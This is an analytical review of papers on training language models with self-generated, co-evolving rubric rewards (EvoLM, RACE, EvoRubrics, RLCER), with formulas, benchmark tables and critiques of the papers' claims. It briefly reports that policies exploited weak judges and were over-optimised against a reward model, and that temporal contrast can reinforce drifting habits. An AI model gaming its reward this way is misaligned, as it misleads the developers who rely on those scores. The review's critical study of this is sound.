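In the policy phase, the model writes one rubric and eight answers for each question. The judge works through the criteria in writing and gives each answer a total score between 0 and 1, and GRPO compares the eight scores. After 50 updates, training switches to the rubric phase for another 50. The model now writes eight rubrics for each question, and the judge applies all of them to the same two answers, one of which counts as better. The reward for a rubric $r$ is

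$$R = 0.7\,\big(J(q,r,a^+) - J(q,r,a^-)\big) + 0.3\,F(r)$$

where $J$ is the judge's score, $q$ the question, $a^+$ the better answer and $a^-$ the worse one. $F(r)$ is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 if not. A well-formed rubric under which the two answers score 0.9 and 0.4 earns 0.65. One under which both score 0.9 earns only 0.30.

The formula simplifies a statistical argument. Li and colleagues treat the rubric as the hidden cause of a preference and extend the Bradley–Terry model to

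$$P(a^+ \text{ beats } a^- \mid q, r) = \sigma\big(J(q,r,a^+) - J(q,r,a^-)\big)$$

Training should then find rubrics that make the recorded preferences likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from the rubrics the starting model would write. The reward that follows is $\log P$, but the team found the difference in scores, or margin, more practical. An earlier version of the work, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, gave a rubric a reward of 1 if the judge ranked the pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

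Li and colleagues make pairs of better and worse answers without anyone labeling them. In one method, called temporal contrast, the better answer comes from the current policy and the worse one from the same policy 20 to 100 steps earlier. They assume that the policy has improved in between. In a second method, the model guesses the question behind a good answer and then answers its own guess, which tends to produce a reply that doesn't address the original question. In a third, the model writes one answer with a rubric in view and another without.

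The paper is inconsistent about which of these it used. Its main text describes a default that mixes all three, but its ablation table and an appendix identify temporal contrast alone as the main run. In that table, the mixture averaged 67.8 on the final benchmarks and temporal contrast averaged 69.3, so the headline result depends entirely on the assumption that later answers are better.

### The rectangle problem

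In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The answer is 144, the area of a square with sides of 12.

| Weight | Prompted Qwen3-8B | Weight | After EvoLM training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Applies the perimeter formula | 0.80 | Gives the correct area of 144, derived from the perimeter of 48 |
| 0.20 | Writes the area in terms of one variable | 0.15 | Uses the perimeter and area formulas correctly |
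| 0.20 | Uses a sound method to find the maximum | 0.05 | Explains the steps logically |
| 0.20 | Calculates the maximum area correctly | | |
| 0.20 | Explains that the best rectangle is a square | | |

Suppose one answer is fully correct and another is correct until the end, where it multiplies 12 by 12 and gets 124. A perfect judge would give them 1.0 and 0.8 under the first rubric, and 1.0 and 0.2 under the second. The first rubric therefore earns a reward of 0.44 and the second 0.86. The second rubric is also easier to apply, because a judge that is bad at maths can look for the number 144.

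Outside maths, the trained rubrics replaced labels with specific instructions. For a summary with formatting rules, the label "Keyword Frequency" became a check that each paragraph uses the word "innovation" at least twice. Across 100 prompts, the share of criteria that were only short labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

Li and colleagues prompted the rubric generator to include an answer check, although they present the check as a strategy the generator discovered. For questions with short, checkable answers, their prompt specifies a criterion of the form "the answer is equivalent to XXX", with a suggested weight of 0.8. By step 100, the rectangle rubric already had a criterion for 144 with that weight. Later training mostly added detail to it.

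In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of EvoLM. Its final rubric for this problem required only the correct maximum area and didn't contain 144. On their 100 test prompts, 11.8% of the copy's criteria were still short labels, perhaps because the two teams prompted the rubric generator differently.

The rubric generator sees only the question, so it has to solve the problem itself to get the 144 it writes into the rubric. If it gets 140 instead, the judge will reward answers of 140. Such an answer key has the same weakness as the self-written references that Krumdick and colleagues tested, and training on it resembles the sharpening that He and colleagues describe for majority votes. EvoLM's policy scored 95.8 and 94.5 on the two maths benchmarks, compared with 95.5 and 94.6 for the policy trained on the model's own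 prompted rubrics, so the trained rubrics brought no clear gain in maths.

### The scores

Li and colleagues tested the policies on twelve benchmarks in maths, programming, reasoning, knowledge, instruction following and open-ended writing. They also measured each reward source on RewardBench 2, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Reward source | Policy's average on 12 benchmarks | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
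|---|---|---|
| EvoLM, rubrics and policy trained in alternation | 69.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B's own rubrics, prompted only | 67.5 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1's rubrics, prompted only | 66.7 | 36.6 |
| Skywork reward model | 59.7 | 86.4 |

The abstract reports that EvoLM outperforms GPT-4.1's rubrics by 3.9% and the Skywork model by 16%. These are relative differences, and the absolute differences are 2.6 and 9.6 points.

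In the RewardBench 2 column, the order of the rewards is nearly the reverse of their order by policy average, another sign that accuracy on fixed answers poorly predicts how useful a reward is in training. For the rubrics, though, this accuracy also depends on the small judge that applies them. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 applied EvoLM's rubrics instead, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 62.4%. Prompted rubrics reached 39.7% with the same larger judge.

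The proprietary model's rubrics did no better than those Qwen3-8B wrote without any rubric training. Li and colleagues also tested two versions in which they trained a rubric generator first and then froze it while the policy learned. These averaged 68.0 and 68.3, about one point below training the generator and policy together.

### How much of the lead is real

Most of EvoLM's lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics comes from one programming benchmark, HumanEval+, where it scores 86.2 against 58.7. That difference adds 2.3 points to its lead in the twelve-benchmark average.

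| | EvoLM | Own prompted rubrics | GPT-4.1's rubrics | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 benchmarks | 69.3 | 67.5 | 66.7 | 59.7 |
| Without HumanEval+ | 67.7 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 60.7 |
| Without HumanEval+ and ZebraLogic | 66.3 | 65.2 | 66.0 | 61.2 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended answers) | 42.2 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 28.3 |

HumanEval+ scores also varied between versions of EvoLM, from 71.9 to 88.8. On MBPP+, the other programming benchmark, EvoLM led GPT-4.1's rubrics by only 3.4 points. Part of the difference on HumanEval+ may therefore reflect how the policies laid out their code rather than how well they programmed.

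AlpacaEval is the only open-ended benchmark of the twelve and the closest to the tasks that rubrics are meant for. EvoLM scored lower on it than both policies trained with prompted rubrics.

The Skywork policy's poor result is more robust. HumanEval+ and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, account for over half of its deficit, but it still trails EvoLM by about 5 points on the other ten benchmarks. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to over-optimisation. They don't plot the policy's quality over time, so it's unclear whether an earlier checkpoint would have scored much higher. A reward model built for this policy might also have done better, given what Malik and colleagues found about reward models from other lineages. The result shows that one strong reward model trained one policy badly under one set of training settings, but it doesn't establish a limit on scalar rewards in general.

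The main tables and appendices don't include scores for Qwen3-8B before this training, so some or all of the policies could be worse than the model they started from. The appendices don't report repeated runs either, so it's unclear how much the scores vary by chance.

In the paper's summary table, the averages for the Qwen3-8B versions of EvoLM range from 66.5 to 69.5, a wider spread than the 2.6-point lead. Some of that spread presumably reflects differences in design. The eighteen versions other than the main one average 68.3, which is probably a fairer estimate of what the method achieves, because the main version is among the best of many, while each baseline had only one attempt.

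Two of these versions are hard to explain if good rubrics drive the results. The best version scored 69.5 with no reward for correct format, and by the end of training only 23% of its rubrics were valid. Another used a 0.6-billion-parameter judge that scored 22.1% on RewardBench 2, no better than guessing. Its policy still averaged 67.9, higher than the policies trained with prompted rubrics and the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. Li and colleagues conclude that the method is robust, but the same scores would appear if the starting model already scored about 67 or 68 and the rubrics changed it very little.

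IFEval is meant to check whether an answer follows precise instructions, but the standard set-up also applied its checks to Qwen3's private reasoning. When Chen and colleagues graded only the final answer, their copy of EvoLM scored 77.6, compared with the 37.7 reported in the original paper.

The results on other models are mixed. Olmo 3 7B averaged 64.0 with co-trained rubrics and 63.9 with prompted ones. Llama 3.1 8B reached 43.8 with co-trained rubrics and 42.2 with prompted ones, but its MMLU score fell from 67.7 to 47.7.

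A test that involved no further policy training gives better evidence that the training improved the rubrics. Li and colleagues compared how each set of rubrics ranked answers with how rubrics written by experts ranked them. On medical questions from HealthBench, EvoLM's rubrics agreed with the experts' rubrics on the order of 58.4% of pairs, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1's rubrics and 53.0% for the untrained model's. On a set of research questions, the figures were 59.3%, 51.0% and 57.2%. GPT-4.1 applied the experts' rubrics, and the 1.7-billion-parameter judge applied all the others. Guessing would score about 50%, so the improvement is real but modest.

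### What remains external

Li and colleagues describe EvoLM as self-improvement without external supervision. Nobody supplies preference labels during training, but human work still shapes the reward. The 271,000 training prompts come from the Tülu 3 collection, which includes real users' questions and synthetic ones. Li and colleagues also wrote the instructions for making rubrics, including the advice about answer checks.

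Alibaba, which developed both Qwen3-8B and the judge, had already post-trained them. Some of the judgement that EvoLM draws out may come from that post-training rather than from pretraining. Starting from a model that had only been pretrained would have tested the claim more directly.

No policy in the comparison learned directly from human labels, so the experiment can't show that human judgement limits what a policy learns. The experiment also tests proprietary supervision only partially, because GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics but Qwen3-1.7B did all the scoring. A developer who pays for a proprietary model would normally have it judge the answers too.

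Li and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen judge limits how complex the criteria can become. A criterion such as "the proof is valid" is of little use if the judge can't follow the proof. Liu and colleagues found that policies exploited weak judges even with detailed rubrics, and EvoLM's reward still depends on such a judge. Larger judges did not clearly help. A 14-billion-parameter judge raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 to 67.6%, but the policy trained with it averaged 69.0.

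### Deciding which answer is better

To reward a rubric for separating two answers, the developer must first decide which one should score higher. EvoLM favors the later answer, which works only while the policy is improving. In Chen and colleagues' copy of EvoLM, the average on five benchmarks rose from 60.8 to 61.0 over the second half of training, so the later answers in that half may have been different without being much better.

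If a policy drifts towards a bad habit, such as using too many headings, temporal contrast can reinforce it. In many pairs, the later answer then has more headings, so a criterion that rewards headings has a positive margin on average. Length similarly distinguished the preferred answer in Curci and colleagues' fixed pairs.

Ding and colleagues use human-written rubrics to prevent this kind of drift. In EvoRubrics, the policy and the rubric generator are two small sets of added weights on one shared model, and both are updated at every training step. The policy writes several answers, the generator writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every combination. An answer's reward is its average score over all the rubrics. A rubric's reward has four equal parts: how widely it spreads the scores, how varied its criteria are, how closely it resembles an existing reference rubric, and how much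 the policy's answers improve, as measured by the reference rubric, when the policy revises them with the generated rubric in view.

A wide spread of scores doesn't show that a rubric is right. If a rubric gives two good answers 0.9 each and two bad ones 0.3 each, the standard deviation is 0.3, and it stays 0.3 if the scores are reversed. The reference rubrics provide the missing information about which answers should score higher.

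Ding and colleagues also tried a fully self-supervised version, which drops the comparison with the reference and measures improvement with the generated rubric. This does little to correct a bad rubric, because a policy can also revise its answers to satisfy bad criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench questions and tested it on harder ones, on a second medical benchmark and on two general benchmarks.

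| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Trained on fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics, fully self-supervised | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |
| EvoRubrics, with reference rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |

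Each reinforcement learning run started from the model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The self-supervised version achieved most of the HealthBench gain but fell below its starting point on the other three benchmarks. The version with reference rubrics improved on all four. Human-written criteria worked best when the rubrics could also change with the policy, since training on fixed reference rubrics alone also lowered the other three scores.

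The self-supervised version also relied on an outside judge during training, the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The same model judged the answers in the evaluation, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect its preferences. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

In mathematics, correct answers can be used to check a model's self-made rubrics. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) have a model write criteria for its own reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours. Their method, RLCER, counts a criterion as valid only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer across several attempts. If four of eight attempts are correct, and three of the correct ones but only one of the wrong ones meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion counts. A criterion that all eight attempts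 meet doesn't count, because it can't distinguish correct attempts from wrong ones. The model's main reward for writing rubrics is the share of its criteria that are valid.

RLCER needs an answer key, and a separate frozen model checks whether the reasoning meets each criterion. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the RLCER policy averaged 66.7. But they trained it only on maths problems, while EvoLM's prompts covered many subjects, so the 2.6-point difference between them is weak evidence about the two ways of choosing rubrics.

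### When every answer scores the same

Chen and colleagues found that training the rubric writer only partly achieved its purpose of keeping the reward informative as the policy improved. In their copy of EvoLM, all eight answers got the same score on 27–32% of test questions up to step 800, and on 44% at step 1,000. EvoLM's training program discards such questions and draws new ones, so they waste computing time more than they weaken the updates.

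Chen and colleagues' own method, RACE, switches between phases according to the rewards instead of every 50 steps. It moves to the rubric phase when, in too many groups, the answers all get high and nearly equal scores, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving. RACE trains the rubric generator on groups in which the answers vary but the rubric fails to distinguish them, and excludes groups in which the answers are nearly identical.

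RACE pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers under the old rubric. The reward for a new rubric is its margin on that pair divided by the old margin, clipped to between −1 and 1. If the old rubric separated the answers by 0.10 and the new one separates them by 0.08, the reward is 0.8. A new rubric that reverses the order gets a negative reward, even if the old rubric ranked the answers wrongly. When the old scores are tied, a fixed rule unrelated to quality decides which answer counts as better.

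On eight of the twelve benchmarks, RACE averaged 73.0 and EvoLM 71.3. GPT-4.1's rubrics averaged 71.0, so EvoLM's lead over them shrinks to 0.3 points on this set, which leaves out HumanEval+. Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times but took the baseline figures from earlier reports. RACE's results were also sensitive to its settings. Halving the target share of discarded groups lowered its average to 71.4, mostly because the score on one reasoning benchmark dropped from 72.3 to 63.8.

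RACE reduced the loss of signal but did not eliminate it. All eight answers still got the same score in 24.5% of groups, and in nearly all of those groups that score was at least 0.8. The policy had met the criteria, and the rubric generator had not yet produced harder ones that the small judge could apply.
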